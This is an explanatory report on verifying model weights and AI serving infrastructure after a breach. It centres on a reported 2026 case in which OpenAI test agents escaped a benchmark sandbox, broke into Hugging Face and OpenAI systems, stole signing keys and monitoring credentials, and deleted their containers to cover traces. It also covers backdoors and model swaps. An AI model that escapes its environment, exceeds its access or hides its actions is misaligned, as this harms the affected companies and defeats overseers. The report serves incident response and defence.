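# Verifying the integrity of model weights and inference infrastructure after a compromise

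## What does it mean to trust an AI serving system after an intrusion?

An AI serving system is the set of machines and programs that runs a trained AI model and returns its answers to users. The model consists mostly of weights, a very large set of numbers, fixed by training, that determine how it responds. The serving system loads the weights into graphics processors (GPUs) to compute answers. After an intrusion, the operator has to work out whether anyone has changed the machines, the software or the weights without authorisation. Security engineers call the absence of such changes integrity. Any company that hosts models can face this problem, as Hugging Face did after the intrusion of July 2026. Checking the weights alone is not enough, because changes elsewhere in the system can also alter the answers.

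### The layers beneath one answer

In many data centres, a user's question to a hosted model first reaches a data processing unit (DPU), a network card with its own processor and operating system. A DPU can filter and reroute traffic, and in some clusters it also presents remote storage to the server as if it were a local disk. Whoever controls the card may therefore be able to alter both the unencrypted messages passing through it and the files that the server loads.

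A baseboard management controller (BMC) is a small computer on the server board that lets administrators switch the machine on, reinstall it and update it remotely. The BMC matters because it can often replace firmware, the low-level software in the chips of the mainboard, GPU, network card and disks, even though the user's question never passes through it. Firmware runs before or beneath the operating system, and every program above it depends on it for accurate information about the hardware.

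The operating system comes next, along with its drivers, including the one that moves data into the GPU. Its core, the kernel, can read and write the memory of almost every program on the machine. Many servers use secure boot, which checks that the kernel carries a valid signature, but only at start-up. *FlexServe* (2026), a design for running language models on mobile devices, assumes that secure boot protects the initial kernel but still treats the kernel as hostile, because an attacker who exploits a bug later can change arbitrary pages of memory. Data-centre servers face much the same risk.

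The control plane decides what runs on the server and with which permissions. An intruder who holds its rights can make the cluster start a different service without changing any model files. Normally, the control plane starts a container, which packages a program with the libraries it needs. The program in this container is the inference server, which loads the model, groups many users' requests, runs them through the weights and assembles the output. *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing* (2026) draws on GRIEF, a tool that searches for bugs by generating unusual inputs. It argues that bugs in the inference server can affect the correctness of answers as well as the availability of the service, because the server processes requests together and reuses state between them. Engineers have tended to treat this code as relevant only to performance, but an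 intruder who edits it can also corrupt the answers.

The inference server's configuration specifies which checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) to load, which standing instructions to place before the user's question, which safety filters to apply, and which adapters (small files of extra weights that adjust a model's behaviour) to add. Changing one line can make the server load a different model while the original file remains unchanged on disk.

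A serving system holds at least two copies of the model weights. One is in the weight store, the storage system from which servers load checkpoints. Another is in GPU memory, often split across several GPUs and sometimes converted to a less precise number format. The server uses this copy to produce answers. It can run for weeks without rereading the disk, so an intact file in the store doesn't prove that the weights in GPU memory are intact. An attacker can also change the answers without changing the weights. *FlexServe* protects the weights from a hostile kernel, but it cannot stop an attacker from tampering with the questions and answers of ordinary applications on the same device.

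### Stolen weights and changed weights

Information security traditionally separates confidentiality (the data stay secret), integrity (the data stay unaltered) and availability (the system stays up). In *AI Integrity*, a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) apply these categories to AI and find that integrity has been neglected. Companies have a commercial incentive to maintain availability because outages cost them money. RAND, a research organisation, has published a threat model and defensive framework for weight theft, but Banerjee and Aarne found no equivalent for tampering.

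An attacker can steal model weights or tamper with them without doing both. Theft requires read access to the weight store and a way to move the data out, which amounts to 140 gigabytes for a model with 70 billion weights at two bytes each. Tampering requires write access, but no data has to leave. Finding no sign of exfiltration is therefore not evidence that the weights are intact.

Legal 500's *When The Model Becomes The Crime Scene* (2026), a commentary for lawyers, describes the same shift from asking what the intruder took to asking what the intruder altered. It also says file-integrity checks are of little help where a compromise of a language model leaves no reliable forensic records. That assessment fits an attack that poisoned the training data months earlier, because the weight file was already corrupt when it was first saved. It fits much less well when an intruder has replaced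 a file on a server, which these checks are designed to detect.

Banerjee and Aarne distinguish between changing a model to sabotage it and changing it to subvert it. Sabotage makes the model less intelligent, less able to act on its own, or slower to run. Subversion embeds behaviour that serves the attacker, and they describe three grades of it. A systematic political bias appears across many answers, so evaluators can find it by asking enough questions. A backdoor stays hidden until a chosen trigger appears in the input. A secret loyalty needs no trigger, because the model itself schemes for the attacker across many situations. When they wrote, they judged that models couldn't yet do this but might be able to in the near future.

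This distinction affects what an operator can learn from tests. Sabotage should be visible on benchmarks, and Banerjee and Aarne call it relatively straightforward to detect. In an earlier blog post, Banerjee was a little less sure, noting that an attack can hurt real-world performance without hurting benchmark scores, and that a drop in scores may be hard to trace to its source. Nobody claims that ordinary testing is enough to detect backdoors.

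Banerjee and Aarne's ranking of attack routes needs some adjustment after an intrusion. They put poisoned training data first and give direct edits to the weights a low priority because, they argue, such edits leave clear signatures. Their examples are setting weights to zero, which is easy to detect by looking for zeros, and adding random noise, which raises the model's prediction error above the value the developer logged for that checkpoint. But these are crude edits, and checking for noise this way works only if the intruder could not rewrite the log. The one other route Banerjee and Aarne single out as a concern is the model swap, in which an attacker trains a poisoned model elsewhere and substitutes it for the real one. Banerjee points out that a swap bypasses every defence of the training data. It requires access to deployment infrastructure, and after a break-in at a serving cluster,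 an operator has to assume the intruder had that access.

### Digests, signatures and what they rest on

The basic tool against a swap is the cryptographic hash function. It takes a file of any length and computes a short value of fixed length, the digest. The same file always gives the same digest, and the smallest change gives a different one. Take a file that contains only the word "hello". Capitalising its first letter flips a single bit, and the common hash function SHA-256 responds like this:

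| Contents of the file | SHA-256 digest (first 16 of 64 characters) |
|---|---|
| hello | 2cf24dba5fb0a30e |
| Hello | 185f8db32271fe25 |

An operator who recorded the upper digest before the intrusion and now computes the lower one knows that the file has changed, but not how or who changed it. A matching digest is strong evidence that the file is unchanged, because an attacker without some unknown mathematical shortcut would need about 2²⁵⁶ attempts, or roughly 10⁷⁷, to build a different file with the same SHA-256 digest. The same is true whether the file contains five letters or 140 gigabytes of weights.

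The digest on the operator's note is a reference value, a trusted figure to compare with the present state. If the note is kept in the same store as the file, an intruder who replaces the file can also replace the note. Digital signatures help because the file's publisher uses a private key to compute a signature from the digest. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature matches the digest, and nobody without the private key can feasibly produce a valid one. A signed reference value can therefore be kept in untrusted storage, which is the idea behind model signing. But a signature proves only that someone used the key, so if the intruder reached the signing machine, altered weights can have a valid signature.

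So each check depends on another. The file check depends on the digest, the digest on the signature, the signature on a public key and the verification program, and that program on the machine where it runs. The chain has to stop at a component whose correctness the operator assumes, called the root of trust. It may be a key that a manufacturer fixed in a chip, or a laptop that has never been online. Every root of trust leaves some things unchecked. In *FlexServe*, the root is a small monitor program together with the software in a protected part of the processor, and the design does not cover physical attacks.

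After an intrusion, the choice of root of trust matters more than the choice of hash function, because reports from a compromised machine can be false. If an operator logs in to a suspect server and hashes the weight file there, the hashing program gets the file's contents from the kernel. An intruder who controls the kernel can give the hashing program the original bytes and the inference server different ones, so a matching digest doesn't show that the server is using the original weights. A better scanner on the same machine has the same problem because it gets its bytes from the same kernel.

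Evidence therefore has to come from something the intruder could not reach at any time during the compromise window, the period from the earliest possible access to the confirmed removal. For example, a separate machine can read the disk, the reference value can come from offline media, or a chip in the server can sign a report of the firmware it measured (attestation). Each of these methods depends on the investigation's findings about what the intruder could not reach, and is subject to the uncertainty in those findings.

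### Three kinds of evidence

Broadly, an operator can show that a component matches a trusted reference, rebuild it from trusted sources, or observe that it behaves as expected.

Comparison with a reference is the most exact method, since it catches a single flipped bit. But a match establishes only that nothing has changed since the operator took the reference value. Banerjee and Aarne cite work by Anthropic researchers in which 250 malicious documents in the training data were enough to plant a backdoor in models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters. A model poisoned this way before its release would still match its reference digest.

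The great advantage of rebuilding is that the operator doesn't need to find out what the intruder did. They discard the suspect container or operating system and build it again from sources and on machines that the intruder could not change. The result is only as trustworthy as those sources and machines, and rebuilding restores only what it overwrites.

Testing the system's behaviour is the only way of gathering evidence that exercises every layer at once, from the network card to the weights in GPU memory. It also gives the weakest evidence against an adversary, because no test set covers a noticeable share of the possible inputs. A prompt of only 20 tokens (word fragments) from a vocabulary of 100,000 can take 10¹⁰⁰ forms. Passing a test shows only how the system responded to the tested inputs on that occasion.

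All three are available for ordinary software, and a programmer can also read the code. Weights can't be read that way. Banerjee and Aarne point out that developers write explicit instructions into a conventional program, whereas a model learns its behaviour from data, and malicious behaviour it has learned may not leave an obvious trace. Interpretability researchers have made some progress in finding structure in weights, but nobody can read through 70 billion numbers and pick out the one that looks wrong.

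Retraining a large model also mostly fails as a way to check suspect weights, because it takes a great deal of time and money and would almost certainly produce a different file. One reason the file would differ is that computers round numbers, so a sum can depend on the order of its terms. In standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. GPUs divide each large sum among thousands of parallel threads, which may finish in a different order on each run, and the tiny discrepancies grow over many training steps. Engineers can force a fixed order, which slows training, but they must also keep the hardware, software and data sequence identical, and long runs on thousands of GPUs seldom meet these conditions. Even if the new weights were just as good, their digest would not match the old one, so retraining can replace a suspect model but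 cannot show whether it was altered.

Steps after training are easier to verify. Converting a checkpoint to a less precise number format can be a fixed calculation, so an operator can repeat it from a trusted original and compare the results. For the original, comparison with a reference is close to the only strong evidence. An operator who didn't record a digest before the break-in and keep it out of the intruder's reach can't make up for that afterwards.

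### Where the problem sits in incident response

The standard guide for security teams responding to a break-in is Special Publication 800-61, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its 2012 edition described a cycle of preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and post-incident activity. In Revision 3, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management*, Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues (2025) spread this work over the six functions of NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework: Govern, Identify, Protect, Detect, Respond and Recover. They explain that incidents used to be rare and narrow, and that recovery used to take a day or two but now often takes weeks or months.

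Containment stops the incident from spreading, for instance by cutting suspect GPU servers off from the network. Eradication removes the intruder's ways in and the means of persistence, by which an intruder keeps access through restarts and reinstallation. This involves deleting malware, disabling breached accounts and closing the vulnerabilities that the intruder exploited. Recovery restores normal operation and confirms that systems are working normally. Nelson and colleagues note that a quick return to service can conflict with a thorough investigation. On a GPU cluster, for example, wiping a server may destroy the only record of what the intruder changed on it.

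The team should check backups for signs of compromise or corruption before restoring from them, then verify the integrity of the restored systems before production use. A checkpoint in the weight store counts as a backup and needs the same checks. Nelson and colleagues also say that if the intruder was highly sophisticated and the full scope of their methods remains unknown, the team may need to replace the hardware of every compromised system.

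Revision 3 omits detailed procedures because NIST found that they change too often to maintain in a single document. NIST is preparing a companion for AI, the *Cybersecurity AI Profile* (2025), now a preliminary draft. In it, NIST recognises that recovery can mean anything from restoring a backup to retraining a model completely, and recommends keeping versions of models and potentially datasets, as well as code. Its guidance on checking restored backups is uneven. For AI that an organisation uses in its cyber defence, NIST advises testing model backups for poisoning and checking restored models for any that remains. For the AI systems that the organisation is trying to protect, NIST says only, in the entry on verifying restored assets, that standard cybersecurity practices apply. Standard practice is to look for indicators of compromise, but the draft doesn't explain what such an indicator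 would be in a file of 70 billion numbers. The text may change, as the project page, now titled NIST's *Cyber SI Profile* ("SI" for super intelligence), lists the draft as under review after public comment.

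## Which machines have to be treated as compromised?

After an intrusion, the operator has to decide which machines to distrust, a step that security teams call scoping. It is safer to include every machine that the intruder had the means to change during the compromise window. A list of only the machines on which investigators found something wrong is too short, because it misses any machine where the changes left no readable trace.

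### From access to doubt

The compromise window often starts well before the first alert, and it ends only when the operator has confirmed that none of the intruder's access still works. Anything written during that window is suspect, including backups and digests. If the start is uncertain, the operator has to choose an early date, because restoring a backup made even one day after the real start can bring back the intruder's changes.

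Investigators then list every credential (password, access token or cryptographic key) that the intruder could have read. A container often receives several at start-up, and anyone who can run commands inside it can usually read them all, even if the logs show the use of only one. One credential can also lead to another. Suppose a container holds a token for a storage bucket, the bucket holds a backup of some settings, and the settings include an administrator's key for the cluster. Even if the intruder never opened the backup, they had a path from that container to every machine in the cluster. The operator can draw these relations as a graph, with an arrow wherever control of one thing gives control of another. Everything reachable from the point of entry along the arrows has to be treated as compromised.

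Logs can justify taking a machine off the list only if they would have recorded the change and the intruder couldn't edit them. A cloud provider's record of writes to a bucket can meet both conditions if it is kept in a separate account, but a host's own system log can't if the intruder had administrator rights there, because they could have edited it.

| Access the intruder held | What they could have changed | Layers in doubt |
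|---|---|---|
| Inside one container | The program there, its output, and any storage its credentials can write to | That container and storage; also the host, if its kernel had an exploitable flaw |
| Root (full administrator rights) on a host | The operating system, drivers, containers, and weights in GPU memory | Everything running on the host, and any firmware that the host can update |
| Cluster administrator | Which containers run where, with which settings and secrets | The control plane and every host in the cluster |
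| BMC or DPU | Depending on the device: firmware, boot settings, network traffic, remote disks | The whole server, even after someone reinstalls its operating system |
| Signing key | Anything that other systems accept because of its signature | Every token, image or file signed with the key since its earliest possible theft |
| Write access to source control | Code, build scripts and configuration | The build machines, and every image or package built since then |
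| Write access to the weight store | Checkpoints, and any manifests kept beside them | Every checkpoint in the store, and every server that has loaded one since |

An attacker with one kind of access can often gain another. A cluster administrator can usually start a container with a host's disk attached and so become root on that host, which is why the third row covers every host in the cluster. Whether root access also puts the firmware in doubt depends on the hardware, because some devices accept only updates signed by the manufacturer.

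The first row is easy to underestimate because containers on a host normally share its kernel, so a kernel flaw can let a program in one container take over the machine. In iximiuz Labs' *Thoughts on OpenAI's accidental attack against Hugging Face*, a container specialist concludes from this that containers don't contain the programs they run. If the kernel lacked a security patch at any time in the window, the host also has to be treated as compromised.

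### What Hugging Face had to distrust

In July 2026, AI agents (models that run commands and use tools on their own) in a test environment at OpenAI broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets that users upload. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the company was measuring the hacking skills of two models on a benchmark called ExploitGym. The agents escaped their isolated environment through a flaw in Artifactory, a program that stores software packages, and searched for the benchmark's solutions, which they inferred might be at Hugging Face. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's dataset-processing workers. They went from one worker to administrator-level access in several clusters in less than 13 hours.

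Hugging Face published its own account of the attack, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. Its investigators recovered about 17,600 attacker actions from 9 to 13 July, according to a summary reproduced in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). They found these actions in the agents' logs on an outside machine that the agents had used as a base, and correlated them with the company's own logs. The total therefore includes actions that never touched Hugging Face and omits any that the logs missed. It is also a poor measure of damage because most of the actions achieved nothing, according to a Hugging Face passage that skybrian reposted in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*.

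The agents' access is a better guide, and it matches most rows of the table. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, an account of the company's findings, describes how they started a container with a host's disk attached, became root on that host and spread to eleven hosts. A single stolen credential then gave them administrator rights in several clusters, because a configuration error had put a shared service account in a group with unrestricted rights. They also took a signing key from the cluster's stored secrets, which let them issue valid identity tokens.

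With another stolen key, the agents joined the company's private network and could reach 181 devices. For each device, the operator has to check whether the agents held a credential or knew of a flaw that would have given them control of it, because being reachable doesn't by itself put a device in scope.

The agents also gained write access to source control. According to noze, Hugging Face's review found no unauthorised commits, branches or workflow changes. OpenAI, however, reports that the agents modified a private repository, opened a draft request to merge the change and triggered an automated build job that ran their code. The change was not merged or released, and the branch no longer exists. The two accounts are compatible if the review covered only what remained in the repositories. Because the build machine ran the agents' code, it and any credentials on it should be treated as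 compromised, even if the repository now looks clean.

Listing the stolen credentials was hard as well, because the agents had compressed and encrypted much of what they sent out. A plain search of the logs found only 25% of the exposed secrets, and investigators recovered the rest by reproducing the agents' encryption key. Replacing only the credentials found by the plain search would have left three quarters of the known total valid. The logs can also be incomplete, and SC Media's *Dead drops in public* notes that both companies' accounts are reconstructions from the traces the intrusion left in logging systems. It makes sense, then, that Hugging Face began replacing secrets more broadly as a precaution, as its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports.

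The same disclosure, dated 16 July, says that the company rebuilt the compromised hosts. The scale became clear only when the Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), which a group of security executives compiled with the company's input, reported that about a third of the infrastructure had needed rebuilding from clean images. Red Sky Alliance's *Rebuilding Hugging Face*, which draws on reporting by The Register, attributes this to pieces of benchmark code that the agents had left across the systems. The responders struggled to tell this code from real rootkits (malware that hides by altering the operating system), so they rebuilt wherever they had any doubt.

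Rob T. Lee, who co-wrote the post-mortem, defends this choice on a page published by SANS, a security-training organisation. The logs were full of rambling text generated by the agents, and he argues that rebuilding is better than reconstructing an attack path that may be partly imaginary. His argument is sound for the hosts where responders found suspicious code, but it doesn't settle what to do with the hosts where they found nothing. Because the agents had administrator rights, whether the rebuilt third included every host in the affected clusters matters more than the size of the fraction.

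### What OpenAI had to distrust

OpenAI had its own intrusion to scope, because agents had also attacked the research systems they ran on. This intrusion covered a much longer period. OpenAI dates the first file that agents wrote to Artifactory to 20 April, and their first internet access through it to 26 May. On 26 June, they exploited a flaw that turned a forged credential into a valid administrator credential. Responders investigated suspicious network activity the next day, linked it to an ExploitGym run and advised that the run didn't need to be stopped.

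On 5 July, after an outage, responders found the administrator-level compromise and took the Artifactory server offline. On 6 July they had a rebuilt server running, with the known routes blocked. By 8 July, agents had used a different flaw to reach the internet through it again. Responders had dealt with one server but left the agents' environment running against the same software.

On 13 July, agents ran code inside Artifactory, stole the key it uses to sign access tokens and forged an administrator credential that it accepted. Six days later, agents running a different model found the key material in a part of Artifactory's cache that anyone could read and made a new administrator credential from it. OpenAI notes that the agents therefore didn't need to keep an implant (malware left behind to preserve access) on the target. Anyone with the key could still have got in even if a scan had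 found no malware on any host.

Later on 19 July, the agents gained root access to a host through a publicly known kernel flaw and administrator rights over a cluster. They attached a copy of a host's disk to their own container. They also read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. OpenAI doesn't report that they used those credentials, but the theft makes a lack of alerts from that tool less reassuring. At 17:11 UTC they deleted containers and storage volumes they had created, so an investigator who looked only at what remained on the cluster would have missed them.

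OpenAI's responders first removed what they could see, shutting down six containers, deleting 22 administrator accounts, disabling 311 package repositories and reimaging the hosts they knew to be compromised (overwriting each system disk with a stored copy). They also started a full rebuild of the compromised cluster, its managed control-plane environment, the database and the storage infrastructure. The full rebuild made sense because the agents had cluster administrator access and could have altered any host. Reimaging only the known hosts would have meant trusting the rest because they showed no traces of tampering.

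OpenAI treated its model weights differently. It shut down the family of research models involved, moved their checkpoints to restricted storage, removed the available copies from their original locations and began rekeying them, which normally means encrypting them under new keys. Finding the checkpoints took time. OpenAI reported that the family was shut down by 23 July, but on 29 July it found another checkpoint, which was receiving little traffic.

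These steps limit who can read or run the weights, but they don't show whether anyone changed the weights. OpenAI's report doesn't describe comparing the checkpoints with earlier digests. OpenAI was mainly concerned that the models themselves had driven the attack, so it put containment first. An operator who wants to return checkpoints to service also needs to make that comparison.

### "Verified clean" and "no evidence of tampering"

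Hugging Face said in its 16 July disclosure that it had found "no evidence of tampering" with public models, datasets and Spaces (applications that users host on the site), but in the same sentence it described its container images and published packages as "verified clean".

According to noze, the verification compared the images and packages with their expected digests, and they matched. If the agents could reach neither the digests nor the checking machine, that result covers every byte of every file compared.

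How much "no evidence" is worth depends on how likely the search was to find tampering. Let *p* be the probability of tampering before the search and *d* the chance that the search would detect it. If the search raises no false alarms, finding nothing leaves a probability of

*p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*).

If *p*, the probability of tampering before any search, is 10%, a search that would catch 90% of tampering and finds nothing lowers it to 1.1%. A search that would catch only 20% lowers it to 8.2%, and with no search it stays at 10%. In all three cases, an investigator could truthfully report having found no evidence.

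The companies' main claims about integrity differ in this respect:

| Company | What the claim covers | Claim | Reported basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Container images and published packages | Verified clean | Digests matched the expected values |
| Hugging Face | Public models, datasets and Spaces | No evidence of tampering | None given in the disclosure |
| Hugging Face, as noze reports | Source code | No unauthorised commits, branches or workflow changes found | A review after the intrusion |
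| OpenAI | A trusted container image that agents had swapped in a cache | Swap confirmed; no evidence that another workload fetched or ran the false image | OpenAI's investigation |
| OpenAI | Checkpoints of the research models | No claim about integrity | Isolation and rekeying, which don't test it |

The second row matters most to anyone who downloads models from Hugging Face, and it is one of the weaker claims. By 27 July the company's wording was firmer. In the summary that Schneier reproduces, Hugging Face says that the only customer content accessed was five datasets linked to the benchmarks, and that no other customer-facing models, datasets, Spaces or packages "were affected". Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions* (2026) mentions three partial datasets, perhaps because it counts what the agents extracted and Hugging Face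 counts what they accessed. Two more weeks of investigation may well justify the firmer wording, but readers can't tell from it whether the company compared files or searched more logs.

OpenAI's statement about the swapped image has a similar weakness. The agents replaced the image so that a test machine would fetch and run it. "No evidence" is almost as good as verification only if the record of fetches is complete. Gaps would leave some doubt about every machine that requested the image during that time.

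Secondary reports tend to blur the difference between finding no evidence of tampering and verifying that there was none. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* stated that no public models, datasets or Spaces had been tampered with, when the original claim was only that no evidence of tampering had been found. ThaiCERT's *Hugging Face, Major Open-Source AI Platform, Hacked by Automated AI Agent* (2026) made the opposite mistake and reported only "no evidence" of tampering for the supply chain, which had been verified. An operator who relies on a supplier's statement should check the original wording and ask which files the supplier compared, and with what.

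Outside confirmation would help too. Hugging Face said it was working with forensic specialists, but noze still listed independent confirmation as an open question after the timeline came out. OpenAI brought in the security company CrowdStrike to validate key findings.

### Rebuild or keep?

Suppose that an operator has 300 hosts in scope and believes that each has an independent 5% chance of carrying an implant. A scan catches 90% of implants and raises no false alarms. For a host that scans clean, the formula gives

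0.05 × 0.1 / (1 − 0.05 × 0.9) = 0.005 / 0.955 ≈ 0.5%.

A host that scans clean has only a 0.524% chance of having an implant. But if all 300 hosts scan clean, the chance that none has an implant is (1 − 0.00524)³⁰⁰, or about 21%. So there is about a 79% chance that at least one host still has an implant, and the intruder may need only one.

The operator should be surprised by 300 clean results. On these assumptions, about 15 hosts have implants, and the scan should flag 13 or 14 of them. The chance that it flags none is 0.955³⁰⁰, roughly one in a million. If that happens, it is more likely that there were far fewer implants than assumed, or that the scan can't detect them. If the scan flags 14 hosts, as expected, and the operator removes them, there is still about a 78% chance that at least one of the other 286 has an implant.

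Let *p* now be the probability of an implant after the scan, *L* the loss if it stays, and *C* the cost of rebuilding, including downtime. Keeping the host has an expected loss of *p* × *L*, so if rebuilding is certain to remove the implant, the operator should rebuild when *p* × *L* > *C*, or *p* > *C* / *L*. With made-up figures of $2,000 to rebuild a host and $1 million lost per implant, the threshold is 0.2%. If *p* is 0.5%, every host that scanned clean is worth rebuilding.

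Applying the rule to each host separately can give the wrong answer, because one implant might be enough to steal the credentials for every system, and ten would then do little more damage. Suppose the $1 million loss happens only once, however many implants remain among the 300 hosts. Rebuilding a single host then reduces the expected loss by only about $1,100, since the intruder would probably still have another way in. That is less than the $2,000 cost of rebuilding it, so applying the rule to each host separately would seem to justify keeping them all. But rebuilding all 300 costs $600,000 and removes an expected loss of about $790,000. Hosts that share credentials or a network should therefore be assessed as a group.

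Keeping a host also means paying someone to investigate whatever looks suspicious on it. If the investigation costs more than *C*, rebuilding is cheaper even when an implant is unlikely. This may be part of why Hugging Face rebuilt so much, since an analyst could have needed hours to tell each fragment of benchmark code from a rootkit.

The weakest assumption in the example is that the scan's misses are independent. Intruders often install the same implant on many hosts, and a scanner that fails to recognise it on one will probably fail on the others. In the extreme case, the scanner has a 90% chance of recognising the implant everywhere and a 10% chance of recognising it nowhere. For a single host alone, a clean scan still leaves a 0.5% chance of compromise. But if the scan flags about 15 hosts across the fleet, it evidently works on this implant, and the other hosts are free of it.

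If it flags nothing, the operator has to weigh two explanations. Say they thought beforehand that there was an even chance the intruder had left any implants at all, and that each host would carry one with 5% probability if so. After 300 clean results, the probability that the fleet has implants is

0.5 × 0.1 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) ≈ 9%.

There is a 9% chance that the fleet contains about 15 implants and the scanner missed all of them. If the misses were independent, that chance would be about one in a million. Rebuilding the whole fleet costs $600,000, so it is worthwhile if the loss from leaving the implants in place would exceed about $6.6 million.

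Running the same scanner again wouldn't change this figure. A second method helps only to the extent that it fails for different reasons, for example because it reads the disks from a separate machine. In the original example, if a second scan also caught 90% of implants and its misses were independent of the first scan's, the chance that at least one implant survives would fall from 79% to about 15%.

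## What does rebuilding from clean images fix, and what survives it?

Some implants survive a rebuild, although the rule for choosing between rebuilding a host and keeping it assumed that a rebuild always removes them. An intruder can also retake a clean machine within hours if a stolen key still works, or get in through the new image if they controlled the machine that built it. The outcome therefore depends heavily on what the operator rebuilds first.

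### The order of the work

The graph that the operator drew to scope the intrusion also gives the order of the rebuild. The operator should rebuild each system after all the systems whose arrows point to it, because a clean machine that takes its software or permissions from a compromised one won't stay clean. On a typical AI cluster, the operator would first save the evidence, then rebuild the identity systems, the build system and image registry, the control plane, and the GPU hosts, in that order, and load the data last.

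Operators need to save evidence before rebuilding a machine, because wiping the machine destroys it. OpenAI kept the storage of its compromised package server when it took the server offline. On a GPU server, the copy of the weights in GPU memory disappears when the power goes off, and that copy may be the only record of which weights were producing the answers. A server with eight 80-gigabyte GPUs can hold 640 gigabytes of data in GPU memory, so saving the memory of 300 such servers could take 192 terabytes. Most operators would save it only from servers where the logs show the intruder was active, after disconnecting those servers from the network. The copying program still depends on the server's kernel, which the intruder may have altered, so a saved copy may reveal tampering but can't rule it out.

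Identity systems issue logins, certificates and tokens, and administrators need them for every later step. The operator has to replace the signing keys as well as the passwords. A program that receives a signed token often checks only its signature and expiry date, so deleting a false account does not stop an intruder who can sign a token for another account.

The build system and the image registry (where hosts download container images) come next because they supply the software for the rest. The control plane has to be rebuilt before the GPU hosts because it keeps a list of what should be running and starts whatever is missing. If the intruder added a container to that list, the control plane will start it on every newly installed host.

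Data come last in a rebuild partly because only a trustworthy host can check them reliably. Checkpoints in some older formats can also run code when a program opens them, so an altered checkpoint could compromise a clean server.

Real clusters often have circular dependencies. The identity system may run in containers from the registry, while the registry uses the identity system to check who may upload. No rebuild order satisfies both dependencies, so the operator has to break the loop with something from outside the cluster, such as a vendor's installation media and a few administrator accounts tied to new hardware keys.

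### How an old credential undoes a rebuild

Suppose an intruder copies a cluster administrator's key on Friday. On Monday morning, the operator reinstalls one GPU server from a clean image and returns it to work. At noon, the intruder uses the key to start a container with that server's disk attached and becomes root on the server. On Tuesday, the operator replaces every key in the cluster and sends the new ones to the hosts, including this server, where the intruder reads them. The old keys no longer work and the server is listed as rebuilt, but the intruder has a current key to the cluster.

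Something similar may have happened in March 2026 to Trivy, Aqua Security's open-source scanner for known software vulnerabilities. According to Mondoo's *CVE-2026-33634*, attackers first broke in during late February. After the disclosure on 1 March, the maintainers replaced their credentials over several days, so an attacker with one token that still worked could have used it to read the replacements. On 19 March, attackers published a malicious release of Trivy. They also redirected 76 of the 77 version tags of a companion tool, which runs Trivy in automated builds, to credential-stealing malware.

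Mondoo says only that the replacement credentials may have been stolen. But Microsoft (2026) also traces the March attack to access left over from the earlier incident, and Aqua Security (2026) acknowledges "incomplete early containment" and later reuse of the access.

Cloudflare, which runs a worldwide network for delivering and protecting websites, made a simpler mistake in 2023. It failed to change one access token and three service-account credentials after a breach at Okta, which provides login services. SiliconANGLE's *Cloudflare Atlassian server hacked by suspected nation-state attacker* (2024) describes how an attacker used them to reach an internal server and the company's source-code system. In *Thanksgiving 2023 security incident*, Cloudflare reports replacing more than 5,000 credentials, examining 4,893 systems and reimaging every machine in its global network, although it believed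 the attacker's access had been limited.

To avoid a repeat, the operator should revoke all the old credentials at the same time and give new ones only to rebuilt machines. This requires either an outage or a second environment beside the first, with its own identity system and no trust in the old one. With a second environment, the operator moves hosts across in batches and wipes each one on the way. If there are 300 hosts and enough spare capacity to lose 30 at a time, the move takes ten batches. Until it ends, some users still get answers from machines that the operator can't confirm are clean.

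### What makes an image clean?

An image is clean if the intruder could not have changed anything that went into it. To establish this, the operator needs evidence of how the image was built, because inspecting the finished image is not enough.

The simplest image to rebuild from is one built before the compromise window. The operator still has to compare it with a digest kept out of the intruder's reach and make sure the image is old enough. At OpenAI, the earliest known write by an agent to the package server came nearly eleven weeks before responders found the administrator-level compromise, so an image from June would have fallen inside the window.

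Rebuilding from an old image restores its old flaws, perhaps including the one that let the intruder in, along with any passwords stored in it. Hugging Face therefore fixed the flaws in its dataset processing as well as rebuilding the compromised hosts. But patching an old image means adding newer software, and the operator then has to establish where that software came from.

Most build files specify software by name and version tag. The tag's owner, or anyone with the owner's credentials, can often move it to different contents. Docker's *Trivy supply chain compromise* (2026) warned that users who had downloaded Trivy between 19 and 23 March under any of four tags, including "latest", might have had credentials stolen. If the build file specifies a digest instead, the downloading program computes the digest of whatever arrives and rejects anything that doesn't match.

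Pinning digests would also have prevented the image swap that agents made in OpenAI's package server. They sent a request that the server interpreted in two ways, so it fetched their image from an outside account but stored it under a trusted image's name. A host that requested the trusted image by digest would have rejected the substitute. However, pinning doesn't help if the pinned version was already malicious, and any digest added to a build file during the compromise window is suspect.

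Build provenance is a signed statement that links a finished file's digest to the source code and instructions that produced it. Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA), an industry standard, grades provenance by how hard it is to forge. At Build Level 1, the provenance merely exists. At Level 2, a hosted build service signs it. At Level 3, the service also prevents builds from influencing one another and keeps the signing key away from the build steps that developers write. Level 3 is the useful one after an intrusion, because at lower levels someone who can edit a build script may get a valid signature for any file.

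A related framework, in-toto, covers the whole route from source code to release. The project's owner signs a plan that lists the steps and who may perform each one. Whoever performs a step signs a record of the digests of its input and output files. A checker can then compare the digests to see whether an intruder replaced the package between testing and release. Neither in-toto nor SLSA can catch malicious source code that an intruder submitted through a developer's account if the code then went through every approved step.

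An operator can test the build machine if the build is reproducible, meaning that the same source, tools and instructions always produce the same file, bit for bit. The operator can repeat the build on a second machine that the intruder never reached and compare the digests of the two files. This would have helped in the 2020 SolarWinds attack, in which malware on the build server swapped one source file during compilation and then restored the original. The source repository looked clean, and SolarWinds signed the altered software.

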